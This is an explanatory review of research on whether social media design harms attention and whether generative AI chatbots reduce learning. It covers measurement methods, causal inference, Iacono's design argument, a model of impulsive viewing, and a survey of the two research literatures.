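# Social media, attention and generative AI: what the research on platform harms does and does not establish

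## What is being compared, and the terms needed

Research on digital technology and the mind covers two different kinds of product. Social media platforms such as TikTok, Instagram and YouTube choose what each user sees next, mostly to keep that user watching, clicking or coming back. Generative AI systems such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini produce text, code, images or video on request. Critics say the platforms damage focus, reading and learning, and that the AI tools weaken thinking. These harms would arise in different ways and take different studies to detect, though people often treat them as a single problem.

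Suppose a history teacher asks a student for a one-page summary of a chapter each night. On Monday she reads with her phone beside the book. She opens a notification, starts watching short videos, and twenty minutes later returns to a paragraph she no longer remembers. On Tuesday she keeps the phone in a drawer, and nothing interrupts her all evening. She pastes the new chapter into a chatbot on her laptop, asks for a summary, reads the result carefully and hands it in.

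### Distraction, loss and displacement

The obvious harm on Monday is momentary distraction, meaning worse performance that lasts only as long as an interruption or temptation is present. Very little is needed to cause it. *Phone in the Room, Mind on the Roam* cites an experiment in which interruptions of 2.8 seconds increased errors in a step-by-step mental task. In their review, *Smartphones and Cognition*, Wilmer, Sherman and Chein (2017) describe a study in which notifications hurt performance on an attention task even when people never looked at them. They add that mistakes on returning to a task increase steeply once the break exceeds about fifteen seconds.

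A lasting loss of capacity would be more serious. It means that performance stays worse when the technology is absent. For example, after a year of such Mondays, the student might read worse even in a library with no phone in the building. In 2017, Wilmer and colleagues found very little evidence for or against such a loss. In practice, it can be hard to distinguish from distraction. *Acute smartphone use impairs vigilance and inhibition capacities* reports slower reactions, and more failures to hold back a response, just after phone use. This could be ordinary tiredness that a night's sleep would clear, so a test for lasting loss has to take place well after the phone has been put away.

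Displacement is the harm from losing the activity a technology replaces. Someone who watches twenty minutes of video loses twenty minutes of reading, or of sleep if she does the reading later. Susan Neuman examined this idea for television and reading in 1988. In *The Effects of Smartphones on Well-Being*, Kushlev and Leitao (2020) distinguish displacement from interference with whatever a person is doing at the time. They were writing about well-being, but the distinction also applies to attention. Displacement depends on how many minutes the phone takes up, and interference on how often it interrupts. The two are only loosely related. Someone who glances at a phone fifty times for a few seconds loses little time but a lot of concentration, while someone who watches two hours of video after finishing her homework loses a lot of time but little concentration.

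Displacement is also the hardest of these to measure. Heyman and Kushlev (2023), in *Did smartphones enhance or diminish well-being during the COVID-19 pandemic?*, asked people about screen time in bed, total screen time outside work, and whether they had used their phones more than they wanted to. Those answers show how much time people spent on screens, but not what they would have done instead, which determines whether the displacement did any harm.

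On Tuesday, the student was not distracted, and may have concentrated better than she did on Monday. The teacher set the exercise so that she would decide which points in the chapter mattered and put them in her own words, but the chatbot did that work for her. If there is a harm, it is displaced practice, which an attention test that night would not detect. Even a bad exam result in June would not show that she had lost an ability, because she might never have gained it. Experiments on AI and learning usually compare people who practised with AI against people who practised without it, so a lower score in the AI group means a smaller gain than the other group's, not necessarily a decline.

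### Attention as psychologists measure it

Psychologists divide what people call "attention span" into several abilities and test each separately. Sustained attention is the ability to stay on one task over minutes. During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force noticed that radar operators grew less efficient over a shift, which led to the first test of this ability. In 1948 Norman Mackworth had volunteers watch a clock hand for two hours and respond whenever it made a double jump. *Performance-linked visual feedback slows response times during a sustained attention task* recounts that their performance declined after half an hour.

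Modern versions run on a computer. In the gradual-onset continuous performance task, pictures fade slowly into one another. The person presses a button for every city scene (90% of the pictures) and must hold back for every mountain (10%). The pressing soon becomes automatic, and mind-wandering shows up as presses on mountains or as erratic reaction times. Researchers often report a sensitivity score, written d′, which measures how well someone tells the two kinds of picture apart and is unrelated to the effect size d explained below. The test does not suit everyone equally. In *Brain Activity During the Gradual‐Onset Continuous Performance Task in Adolescents* (Awada, Fernandez and colleagues, 2026), 26 teenagers correctly held back for only 28% of the mountains, compared with 74–80% for adults in earlier work. Teenagers' low scores on an adult test are therefore not, by themselves, evidence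 about the effects of phones.

Inhibitory control covers both resisting temptations and impulses and shutting out irrelevant information, according to *Far Transfer Effects of Trainings on Executive Functions in Neurodevelopmental Disorders*. The student needs the first to leave the phone alone and the second to ignore its buzz. In the Stroop test, people name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour. In the flanker test, they report which way an arrow points while neighbouring arrows point the other way. Task switching is the ability to move between tasks or rules. In one test of it, described in *Video Games as a Means to Reduce Age-Related Cognitive Decline*, people judge numbers as high or low, or as odd or even, depending on the colour of the screen. The switch cost is the loss of speed and accuracy when the rule changes.

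These tests have two weaknesses. They show people at their best, in a quiet room with an experimenter nearby, and their results agree only weakly with questionnaires about everyday behaviour (Pitta, 2026, *Executive functions in research and practice*). A student who can concentrate for ten minutes in a laboratory may not do so at home.

The other weakness is that some of the best-known tests don't measure differences between people well. The Stroop effect appears reliably in small groups, but a person who takes the test twice often gets two different scores, as *Reliability and statistical power* explains. Hedge and colleagues named this *The reliability paradox*. It arises partly because laboratories favor tasks that affect nearly everyone to about the same degree, which leaves few differences between people to measure. A survey that compares each person's phone use with their Stroop score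 can therefore miss a real connection, while an experiment may still detect a change in a group's average.

### Engagement, offloading and unaided performance

Engagement optimisation means choosing what a product shows or does in order to raise measured use, such as time spent, clicks or return visits. The motive is mostly advertising, since a platform that captures more attention has more to sell. In *Attention is all they need*, González de la Torre, Pérez-Verdugo and Barandiaran (2024) describe how companies run A/B tests, showing two versions of a feature to large numbers of real users and tuning the design towards the one with more engagement. According to *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems* (2024), the ranking systems behind a feed predict things like whether a user will click, how long they will stay on an item and whether they will return.

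None of these numbers measures whether users were glad of what they saw. In *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020) point out that people reply to a post because it made them angry, or watch a video out of temptation. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) summarises work by Anwar and Hardt that models how a system can exploit the gap between what tempts users and what serves them. The design argument depends on that gap. It blames harm to attention on how companies build platforms and what they build them to maximise, not on the underlying technology.

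AI tools raise a different issue, cognitive offloading, which means using a tool to do mental work one would otherwise do oneself. *Get the unbalance right* (Florean, Stragà and colleagues, 2026) quotes the standard definition from Risko and Gilbert, which is broad enough to include counting on one's fingers. Offloading often helps a great deal. In some experiments, reminders cut memory errors by a factor of ten or more, according to *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading*. The drawback appears when the tool is missing. The psychologist Lauren Richmond, interviewed by the journalist Frankel (2025) in *AI may blunt our thinking skills*, gives the example of a shopper who writes a list, leaves it at home, and does worse than one who had planned to remember the items.

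*Outsourcing cognition* distinguishes assistive offloading, where a tool supports thinking, from substitutive offloading, where it takes over the thinking. A reminder that the history summary is due is assistive, while Tuesday's chatbot was substitutive.

To find out whether this matters, researchers measure unaided performance, meaning how well someone does on a later test without the tool. It can move in the opposite direction from performance with the tool, so good work done with a chatbot can't be used as a measure of learning. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) describes a trial by Bastani and colleagues with roughly 1,000 high-school students. Unrestricted access to GPT-4 raised scores on mathematics practice by 48%, but students who had that access scored 17% lower on a later exam without it than students who had practised alone. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*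 (2026), however, cites an experiment by Karny and colleagues in which AI helped immediately and the researchers detected no later loss of skill.

### How to read the studies

Many studies in this field are correlational, meaning that researchers measure how much people use a technology and how well they concentrate or read, then check whether the two go together. They usually report the result as r, which runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relationship. In one study that Kushlev and Leitao review, phone logs from 101 people showed a correlation of r = .32 between total screen time and number of unlocks. Squaring r gives the share of the variation that the two measures have in common, here about 10%. If both measures follow a bell curve, about 60 of every 100 people with above-average screen time would also be above average in unlocks, compared with 50 if the two were unrelated.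 At r = .10, the shared variation would be 1%, and about 53 of those 100 people would be above average in unlocks.

Even a large correlation does not show what causes it. One possibility is reverse causation, where the supposed effect is the cause. For example, a student who already finds it hard to concentrate, or finds the chapter dull, has more reason to pick up her phone. Causation can also run in both directions at once. *Problematic Smartphone Use and Adolescent Developmental Outcomes* cites evidence that academic stress and smartphone dependence worsen each other over time.

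Another possibility is confounding, in which a third factor drives both measures. Frankel describes a study of 666 people by Michael Gerlich in which those aged 17 to 25 scored about 45% lower on critical thinking than those over 46, and were more likely to say they relied on AI. AI may have weakened the younger group's thinking, but age could also produce this pattern without any effect from AI, because critical thinking may still be developing at 17 and young people take up new tools sooner. Following people for years helps to show which change came first, though a confounder can affect both measures throughout that time.

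Random assignment deals with both problems. If a coin toss decides who gives up a feed or who gets a chatbot, the groups differ only by chance in age, temperament and everything else, including traits nobody measured. Wilmer and colleagues considered random assignment nearly impossible for smartphones because almost everyone already had one, and the few true experiments they found mostly tested momentary effects. Researchers have since run experiments that take something away instead. *Blocking mobile internet on smartphones improves sustained attention* (Castelo, Kushlev and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial in which 467 people blocked the internet on their phones for two weeks but kept calls and texts, as described in McCombs School of Business' *To Be Happier, Take a Vacation … From Your Smartphone*.

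Experiments usually report their results as d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread:

d = (average of group A − average of group B) / standard deviation

Say one group averages 73 on a reading test and another averages 70, with a standard deviation of 10. Then d is 0.3, and the average person in the higher group beats about 62% of the lower group. *Test-retest reliability for common tasks in vision science* explains that studies that test the same people twice often divide the average change by the standard deviation of the individual changes. If a distraction slows people by 30 milliseconds on average, d is 0.5 when that standard deviation is 60 milliseconds and 0.25 when it is 120. So d values from before-and-after comparisons and from separate groups are not always on the same scale, and a larger d need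 not mean a larger change in anyone's life.

Some people in trials also don't follow their instructions. If researchers ask 100 people to block their feeds, 40 might unblock them within days. Comparing only the 60 who persisted with the control group would reintroduce confounding, since people who can stick to a block may well have had better self-control from the start. Intention-to-treat analysis keeps everyone in their randomly assigned group, whether or not they complied. If blocking raises test scores by 5 points for the 60 and does nothing for the rest, the intention-to-treat result is 3 points. This is a fair estimate of the effect of assigning people to a block, but it underestimates the effect of blocking on someone who keeps it up. Intention-to-treat analysis can't solve the problem of participants dropping out before the final test, which is common in studies that run for months.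 In Heyman and Kushlev's study, 41 of the original 202 participants completed the last survey.

### What the evidence has to answer

Randomised trials deserve more weight than surveys in judging whether there is an effect at all, for the reasons above. Psychologist Poppy Watson told UNSW (2024) that research had so far shown a correlation between online content and poorer cognition, but not a causal link.

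A randomised trial can show an effect without showing whether it lasts. In one experiment in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), people who had used AI on reading problems solved fewer of the final three, after the AI was removed, than people who had worked alone. The test came in the same session, so it doesn't show whether the effect would remain a month later.

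To test whether an app's design affects attention, a trial has to change one feature, such as autoplay, and leave the phone and the rest of the app as they were. A trial that blocks mobile internet removes maps, news and work email along with the feed, so losing any of these could explain an improvement in attention. Platforms are well placed to test design because they already run A/B tests that change one feature at a time, though these tests measure engagement rather than attention.

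A finding that chatbots lower unaided performance would not by itself show that the design argument applies to them. The student may have missed an evening's practice by using the chatbot, but she was finished with it in two minutes, and she could have missed just as much if its maker had never tried to keep her using it.

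## The argument that design does the harm, and how it might extend to AI

Carlo Iacono (2026), who works in a university library, set out the design argument in *Your inability to focus isn't a failing. It's a design problem*, written for the online magazine Aeon. He was answering writers who blame screens in general for a decline in reading. He agrees with them that many people struggle to concentrate, but attributes this to commercial choices that companies could have made differently.

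### Iacono's case against the platforms

His main opponent is James Marriott, a British columnist who announced a "post-literate society" in a Substack essay. Iacono thinks that Marriott and others like him treat "screen culture" as one thing with one effect on the mind, although the same device can show rage-bait or the complete works of Shakespeare. He observes that someone who cannot get through a novel may happily watch a three-hour video essay on the decline of the Ottoman Empire, and that a teenager who supposedly has no attention span may play a complicated team game for hours. He reasons that these people can still pay attention, so the difference must lie in the environment.

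The observation shows that people can concentrate on a screen for a long time, but it is weaker evidence about the effect of environments. A three-hour video essay is probably on YouTube, among the same recommendations and autoplay as the short clips, and game companies also work hard to keep people playing. If the environment alone determined whether people could concentrate, video essays and games should fail to hold their attention too. Interest in the subject could explain the difference just as well, and so could the fact that a video keeps playing by itself, while a reader has to keep turning the pages of a novel.

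Iacono then cites measurements by Gloria Mark, a professor of informatics at the University of California, Irvine. In 2004, people spent an average of two and a half minutes on a screen before switching tasks. By 2016, the average was 47 seconds. Iacono writes that this fragmentation is associated with notifications, unpredictable rewards and infinite scroll, rather than with screens in general. He gives no figures for that claim, and Mark's two averages can't establish it, because people also acquired more apps, messages and windows to switch between over those twelve years. The averages also measure how long people stayed on a screen, which may differ from how long they could have stayed on one task if they had tried.

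Iacono argues that apps keep people checking through the same mechanism that keeps gamblers playing. A person who opens an app may find hundreds of likes or nothing at all, and the uncertainty makes it tempting to check again. He argues that platforms use this because attention brings in advertising money. This is a plausible account of why people check their phones so often, but it does not by itself establish a lasting loss of capacity, and Iacono is not very clear about whether he is claiming one. He describes people who cannot sit through novels as having adapted to their surroundings, which sounds permanent. But his most vivid examples, such as a reader with seven tabs open and a phone that vibrates every few minutes, show momentary distraction.

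Much of the essay recounts earlier alarms about popular reading. In 1796 a journal called the *Sylph* complained that women of every age and condition were acquiring a taste for novels. In the late nineteenth century, when boys' periodicals sold more than a million copies a week, British critics worried about "penny dreadfuls", which were cheap, sensational stories. In 1954 the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham attacked comics, and thirteen American states passed laws against them. Iacono thinks that all these alarms were exaggerated but that his own is not, because phones can interrupt people in bed at midnight in a way that printed stories could not.

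He concludes that if screens as such did the damage, people would have to retreat to books, but if companies did it through their choices, the public can challenge, regulate and reverse those choices. He objects most to Marriott naming the technology companies as culprits and then treating the outcome as settled. This is a fair complaint about fatalism, but being easier to fix doesn't make a cause more likely to be the true one.

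Iacono also admires library users who build what he calls "containers for attention". They watch documentaries with a notebook, or read in a quiet room with the phone elsewhere. He considers this architecture, not discipline. But these people have the same apps as everyone else, and they manage better because of what they do themselves.

Earlier versions of the argument came from inside the industry. Tristan Harris, a design ethicist at Google, circulated a presentation there in 2013 that urged colleagues to respect users' attention, and he later compared the phone to a slot machine. James Williams, a former Google strategist who later studied philosophy at Oxford, argued in *Stand Out of Our Light* (2018) that companies build products around goals, such as time on site, that nobody has for their own life. The blog post *Attention* summarizes Iacono's essay and quotes Williams as saying that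 freedom depends on whether people will struggle for ownership of their attention. Williams is concerned with autonomy as much as concentration. A feed can undermine autonomy without impairing concentration, for example when someone spends an hour on it against her own wishes but can still concentrate the next morning.

### The Lancet Psychiatry commission

In November 2026 an expert commission set up by the journal *The Lancet Psychiatry* took a position close to Iacono's. *Major Study Finds That the Internet, With All Its Intentionally Addictive Features* (Wilkins, 2026) reports the commission's estimate that more than 10% of the world's population engages in problematic internet use. This covers compulsive scrolling, online gambling, compulsive spending and excessive gaming that people find hard to control and that harms their health, work, education or social life. The commission blames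 infinite scrolling, targeted recommendations, constant notifications and autoplaying short videos rather than the internet itself, and it therefore expects blanket bans and age limits to serve only as stopgaps.

José César Perales, a professor of experimental psychology at the University of Granada, disputes the headline's description of this as a study. In *Una comisión pide que el uso problemático de internet…* (2026), a collection of expert reactions from Spain's Science Media Centre (SMC España), he points out that the commission's members deliberated and agreed on a position but did no empirical research of their own. Some of the field's leading researchers, particularly the more sceptical ones, were not on the panel. He also considers the literature review selective and says it omits the evidence against the commission's views. The commission acknowledges gaps in the evidence but considers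 it sufficient to justify regulation.

Perales is only one critic, and the panel's consensus could be right. But if he has described the document correctly, it adds the panel's authority to the design argument without providing a new test of it. It also covers a different subject from Iacono's, since a person can lose control of her scrolling, and suffer for it, without performing any differently on a test of sustained attention.

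Perales also objects that the internet is a huge and varied ecosystem rather than a behaviour, and that talk of "problematic internet use" makes about as much sense as talk of problematic use of the urban environment. Gambling can ruin people in a casino as well as on a phone. Iacono makes a very similar complaint, that "screen culture" is not one thing, but concludes that we should look at how companies build particular environments. Perales would instead look at particular behaviours and what they do to people's lives.

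Regulators and courts have started to act on the design argument. Negreiro and Anaç (2026), writing for the European Parliament's research service, report that the European Commission preliminarily found in February 2026 that TikTok's addictive design breaches the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Earlier enforcement had concerned illegal content, data protection or competition. In March a US jury found Meta and YouTube liable for addictive design. Both decisions are important for legal responsibility, but they don't measure users' attention.

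### Four meanings of "design"

People who blame design for the harm may mean different things by "design". *Addictive online design* (2026), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, separates the business model from the features that result from it and from the psychology that makes them work. For the question of attention, it helps to distinguish how the company earns money, what its systems are built to maximise, how the interface behaves, and what the content is.

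The history student spent twenty minutes of her Monday evening on the video app. The app's business model is advertising, so the company earns more when she stays longer. Verfassungsblog (2026), a blog on constitutional law, goes further and treats attention as the business model itself rather than a by-product of design. The ranking system's objective is the number engineers build it to raise, such as expected watch time. Autoplay is an interface feature. The content is the clips, including their length and subject.

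Any of these can occur without the others. Netflix played the next episode automatically for years while earning money only from subscriptions. A feed that shows friends' posts by date can scroll for a very long way without a ranking objective. Newspaper websites earn some of their money from advertising, but their articles have an end. A company that gives up advertising might still optimize for watch time, because people who watch more are more likely to renew.

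The distinction matters most when someone proposes a remedy. A ban on autoplay would leave the objective in place, so engineers could still raise watch time in other ways. A ban on targeted advertising would change the business model but might leave the feed much the same. Researchers also have to choose which of these to study. Opel (2026) describes a University of Bayreuth review of whether the design of short-video platforms, and not just their content, affects young people's thinking and emotions. Its first author, Marlene Ebster, wanted to get beyond general advice such as "less screen time".

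Design and content are hard to separate in practice. An endless, autoplaying feed would not keep people watching for hours if the content didn't interest them. The effect of autoplay depends on what plays next, which depends on the ranking system, and that system also influences what kinds of clips creators make. An experiment that removes one feature from an app therefore measures the feature's effect in combination with that app's content, and the result may not hold for another app.

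### Why people stay longer than they want to

The design argument assumes that people can use a product a lot without wanting to. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) built a mathematical model of how this happens. They begin with a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host could conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, but the guest may be hoping that someone will take it away. The host is assuming that what people choose shows what they want, which economists call revealed preference. Platforms make the same assumption when they judge content by clicks and viewing time.

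In the model, a user sees one item after another, and an impulsive self and a reflective self share control. If an item appeals to the impulsive self, the user moves on to the next one without thinking about leaving. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to stay. Kleinberg and colleagues call the probability p that an item appeals to the impulsive self "moreishness".

A simplified case shows how much this can matter. Suppose the reflective self has had enough, and from then on impulse alone continues the session with the same probability p at each step. The chance of at least one extra item is p, the chance of at least two is p², and so on. The expected number of extra items is the sum:

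p + p² + p³ + … = p / (1 − p)

At p = 0.5, the user sees one unwanted item on average. At p = 0.9 she sees nine, and at 0.95, nineteen. If the student's twenty minutes consisted of forty unwanted thirty-second clips, and that was a typical session, p would be about 0.98. When p is high, a small increase adds a lot of viewing. This is one reason to take seriously an apparently trivial feature like autoplay, which removes a pause of a second or two in which she might have put the phone down.

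The full model also counts what the user gains. Let v be the average value of an item while the reflective self is still interested, and q the probability that its interest survives each item. Let W be the value of whatever else she could be doing in that time. Then:

expected benefit = (v − W) / (1 − q) − pW / (1 − p)

expected session length = 1 / (1 − q) + p / (1 − p)

With the invented values W = 1, v = 1.5 and q = 0.9, and no impulsive viewing, the user watches ten items on average and gains 0.5 from each, for a total benefit of 5. Suppose the company then lengthens the average session to fourteen items. If it does this with content that keeps her interested for longer, her benefit rises to 7. If it uses content that is harder to resist, so that p goes from 0 to 0.8, she watches ten items she wanted and four she didn't, and her benefit falls to 1. The company's records show an average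 of fourteen items in both cases.

If the company keeps raising p, sessions lengthen until p reaches about 0.83, where her benefit is zero. Beyond that point a visit leaves her worse off, and a user who can foresee this stops opening the app. Kleinberg and colleagues offer this as an explanation of why some of the heaviest users suddenly delete their accounts.

Content that is harder to resist is not always worse for the user. Suppose such content is also somewhat better, so that v rises steadily from 1.5 at p = 0 towards 1.9 at p = 1. The user's benefit then grows from 5 to a peak of 6 at p = 0.5, before falling to zero at about p = 0.9. A company that considered only session length would raise p beyond 0.5. The same reasoning applies to interface features, so autoplay could be fine for a lecture series.

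In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, a company wants only to make its users happy but harms them anyway, because it can observe what they do but not whether they benefit. A volunteer who wrote a browser plug-in to re-rank the feed in users' interests would have the same problem without another source of information. So the objective, one of the four meanings of design, can do harm by itself, and a better business model would not necessarily fix it. Kleinberg and colleagues don't deny that the pursuit of profit may be a large part of the problem in reality.

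The model gives less support to claims about attention than Iacono wants. The harm it describes is wasted time, which is a form of displacement. In the model, nothing the user watches changes her later ability to concentrate, and p stays the same however long she has been using the app. Kleinberg and colleagues separate moreishness from addiction for this reason, since in formal models of addiction past consumption changes what a person gets from later consumption. The model explains how a student could lose an evening's reading to the app, but not how she could become a worse reader even when she has no phone with her.

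### Other explanations

An older tradition holds that the medium changes how people think, regardless of who designs it or why. Neil Postman argued in *Amusing Ourselves to Death* (1985) that the form of television turned public argument into entertainment. Nicholas Carr argued in *The Shallows* (2010) that reading online trains people to skim. In *Why Reading Matters*, the computer scientist Cal Newport endorses the claim that reading and writing altered human consciousness and that their decline will bring changes just as large. Marriott belongs to this tradition too, although he also blames the companies.

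One point in its favour is that the complaints predate algorithmic feeds. Newport's *On the Exceptionalism of Books in an Age of Tweets* retells a story that the critic Sven Birkerts published in 1994, about teaching short stories to undergraduates who had never used such feeds. The class went well enough with Washington Irving, Hawthorne and Poe but collapsed when it reached Henry James, and Birkerts decided that the problem went deeper than vocabulary or unfamiliar references. One class is weak evidence, though, and plenty of earlier students must have found Henry James difficult. Postman's example of television doesn't cleanly separate the explanations either, because American broadcasters sold advertising and chased ratings.

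Iacono replies that sustained attention and logical development come from the practice of writing and do not depend on paper. Kant needed a way to write down and revise his thoughts, and a digital document would have worked. Yet Iacono also says that books helped because they end and their pages stay still, and that they remain unmatched for some kinds of sustained thinking. Marriott could agree with all of that. Whether a book's last page counts as part of its medium or its design is mostly a matter of definition, but it is a substantive question whether people read as well on a screen with no links, feed or notifications as they do on paper.

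Another objection is that the design argument pays too little attention to users. Mbioh (2025), in *Social Media Addiction, Behaviourism, and the Limits of the Digital Services Act*, criticises the EU's law for treating people as if they simply respond to stimuli. On this view, the law blames autoplay, infinite scroll and notifications and overlooks the personal, social and structural causes of compulsive use. Mbioh does not reject rules on design but wants to pair them with measures that begin before compulsive use takes hold. Engelsberg Ideas' *How to revive our reading culture* blames culture instead. It describes technology as a convenient scapegoat and argues that the real problem is that society now treats reading as shallow self-expression when it should be a means of self-improvement.

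The same app affects people differently. A student who is lonely, or exhausted after a late shift, has more reason to keep scrolling than a classmate with football practice at seven. The two-selves model allows for this because p depends on the person as well as the content. Kleinberg and colleagues remark that some people can't stop eating nuts while others have no trouble stopping.

But differences between users can't show that design is unimportant. If autoplay added ten minutes a day to everyone's use, a survey comparing users would not detect it. The survey would show only the differences that come from loneliness, work, sleep and temperament, and readers might wrongly conclude that nothing else mattered. To measure the effect of a feature that everyone has, researchers have to change it for some people.

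On the remaining rival view, the alarm itself needs explaining. The psychologist Amy Orben calls the pattern a "Sisyphean cycle" of technology panics. In Iacono's account of her work, each generation fears that a new medium will corrupt the young, and politicians take up the fear, which spares them from dealing with problems such as inequality and underfunded schools. Researchers start too late, and by the time they have found mixed, context-dependent effects, a newer technology has arrived and the cycle begins again. Mike Masnick, founder of the technology blog Techdirt, has long compared the fear of social media with earlier moral panics.

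Some critics of technology share this unease. Dissent's *Attention Stuffed* treats books about the attention crisis as a genre that repeats the same claims about hacked brains, quotations from Pascal and advice about meditation. Griffith Review's *Gutenberg babble* is sympathetic to scepticism about technology but warns that it can become simply reactionary. It also notes that Marriott mourned the decline of literacy on Substack, in paragraphs that would suit X.

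The history of panics is a good reason to start out doubtful about any new alarm, but it can't settle whether this one is false. It is also less reassuring than Iacono suggests, because people who wrongly predict disaster can still be right that something will be lost. Socrates, whom Iacono counts among the false alarmists, worried that writing would make people forgetful because they would stop practising their memory. He may well have been right. Few people today can recite long poems from memory, although most of us think writing was worth it.

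### Extending the argument to AI

The design argument extends easily to AI in one respect, because AI already chooses what appears in feeds. Harris and Aza Raskin made this connection in a 2023 talk, *The A.I. Dilemma*, which described social media as humanity's first contact with AI and generative AI as the second, and warned that the race for attention would become a race for intimacy. Kleinberg and colleagues imagined a party host who could bioengineer chips to maximise how many a guest eats, as an exaggerated picture of a platform selecting from a vast supply of content. A company that generates videos to order for each viewer would come closer to that host than one limited to videos people have already made. The design argument applies to such products unchanged.

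A chatbot that writes a student's homework is a harder case for the design argument. The argument makes linked claims about the company, the user, the harm and the cure, and each needs checking separately.

The argument starts with the maker's objective, which for a video platform is to increase viewing time. It is disputed whether chatbot makers also want people to spend more time on their products, and OpenAI said in 2025 that it does not measure ChatGPT's success by time spent. This may not matter much for homework, since a student may need the chatbot for only two minutes.

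Her aims also differed. On Monday she kept watching after she wanted to stop. On Tuesday she wanted a summary and was pleased with it, and she didn't impulsively carry on longer than she had meant to. If she had a conflict on Tuesday, it was between wanting to finish that night and wanting to know some history by June.

That conflict can cause harm even without engagement optimisation, as another example with invented numbers shows. Suppose writing the summary takes the student 6 units of effort now and gives her skill worth 10 units later, a long-run gain of 4. When she decides, she counts future gains at half their value, so writing the summary seems worth 5 − 6 = −1 to her. Using the chatbot's answer takes almost no effort and teaches her almost nothing, so it seems worth about 0, and she chooses it.

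Before chatbots, the student would have chosen between writing the summary and handing in nothing. Suppose she values writing it at −1 and handing in nothing at −3, because of the immediate embarrassment. Then she would have written it and gained the skill. She is equally impatient in both cases, but the chatbot changed the outcome by offering a painless alternative, and it would have done so even if a charity had built it. Differences between users matter too, since a classmate who gives the future its full weight values the work at 4 and does it with or without a chatbot.

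She loses practice rather than time, and may even have gained half an hour for another subject or for sleep. Socrates is therefore a better guide to chatbots than the critics of penny dreadfuls. He complained that people would stop practising something because a tool did it for them, and nobody had designed writing to be compulsive.

The two problems therefore need different remedies. Natural stopping points, fewer notifications and a different ranking objective might save the student some time on Monday evening, but they wouldn't help on Tuesday, because she had already stopped using the chatbot. A limit on chatbot use could backfire if it discouraged a long conversation in which she tested her own explanation of the chapter but still allowed the two-minute summary. Her teacher might do more good by having students write in class.

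A chatbot that gives a student a finished summary when she pastes in a chapter does so because its maker built it that way. The maker could instead have built it to ask her what she thinks the main points are. Suppose she counts the skill at half its worth, and hints reduce her effort from 6 to 4 while leaving the skill worth 10. She then values the work at 5 − 4 = 1, so she chooses it over the ready-made answer, even though that is still available. If the hints do so much of the thinking that the skill is worth only 7, she values the work at 3.5 − 4 = −0.5 and goes back to the ready-made answer. Whether the design helps therefore depends on how much thinking it leaves to her.

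This reply works only if "design" has a broader meaning than Iacono gave it. If the word covers any choice a maker could have made differently, nearly every harm from a manufactured object is a design problem. Iacono made the more specific claim that companies profit from fragmented attention and build their products to fragment it. Someone can think that chatbots should give hints without believing anything similar about chatbot makers. *Outsourcing cognition* distinguishes tools that support thinking from tools that take it over. That distinction fits the homework case better because it depends on what the student still does herself.

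Kleinberg and colleagues made precise the part of the design argument that does carry over to AI, which is that satisfied use is poor evidence of benefit. If the student gives Tuesday's summary a thumbs-up and the company behind the chatbot concludes that it served her well, the company is making the party host's mistake, even if it has no interest in keeping her online. To learn whether the chatbot helped, the company would have to find out how she does later without it, much as a platform would have to find out whether she was glad of the time she spent.

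Mansfield, Ghai and colleagues (2025), in *From Social Media to Artificial Intelligence*, connect the two technologies differently, as subjects for better research on digital harms to young people. Researchers can apply the same standards of evidence to feeds and chatbots without assuming that both cause harm in the same way. Iacono's essay does not mention chatbots.

### What each view predicts

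The explanations overlap, and several could be true at once, but they imply different results when researchers change one thing and leave the rest alone.

| View | What it predicts for feeds | What it predicts for chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| The engagement objective does the harm | In the same app, ranking clips by what users later say they valued improves attention, even if autoplay stays on | A chatbot tuned for return visits lowers unaided performance more than an equally capable one tuned to finish the task |
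| A particular interface feature does the harm | Turning off autoplay or notifications helps, even if the ranking stays the same | Removing prompts to continue the conversation helps |
| The medium changes thought | People read worse on a quiet screen with no feed, links or advertising than on paper | Getting answers by conversation weakens sustained reading, whatever the maker's motives |
| Habits and circumstances matter more | Changing a feature does little on average, while changes in sleep, workload or routine do more | Students with different goals get very different results from the same chatbot |
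| The alarm is a recurring panic | Better studies find small effects that vary with context | Early alarming results shrink as the research improves |
| Lost practice does the harm | The damage depends on how much reading the feed replaces | The damage depends on how much thinking the tool takes over, even in two-minute sessions |

Time spent is especially useful for telling whether harm comes from engagement or from lost practice. If engagement does the harm, people whose sessions grow longer against their wishes should be worse off, whether they use a feed or a chatbot. If lost practice does the harm, a student who argues with a chatbot for forty minutes may do better on an unaided test than one who copies an answer in two minutes. A survey could mislead, because keen students are probably more willing to argue for that long. Researchers could avoid this problem by randomly assigning students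 to a chatbot that makes them work through the problem or to one that gives the answer.

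## Surveys and follow-up studies of individual users

Researchers can't randomly assign teenagers to use TikTok for five years, so most research on everyday use is correlational. For *A Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition*, Žnidarič, Štrumbelj and Machidon (2026) gathered 565 empirical papers, correlational and otherwise, on the harms of digital technology. Most were about phones, multitasking, social media, or the internet and digital media in general. They searched separately for recent work on AI and found 22 papers.

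### Two literatures with little contact

The two sets of papers cover different outcomes. About 35% of the 565 papers deal with attention, and roughly 20% each with memory, executive functions such as inhibitory control, and academic performance. The 22 AI papers concentrate on critical thinking, creativity, performance on particular tasks and mental health. They rely more on self-reports, and all of them tested people on a single occasion, although two also had parts that lasted some weeks. About three quarters of the 565 papers are also single-occasion studies, but some of the others followed cohorts for years.

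Most of the AI papers have no direct or indirect citation link to the older empirical work, and few cite each other. Žnidarič and colleagues think the AI papers don't cite each other because they appeared so quickly. They acknowledge that some older findings may have reached AI researchers through review articles. Still, chatbot researchers may have to relearn how badly users estimate their own habits, something phone researchers have spent years learning.

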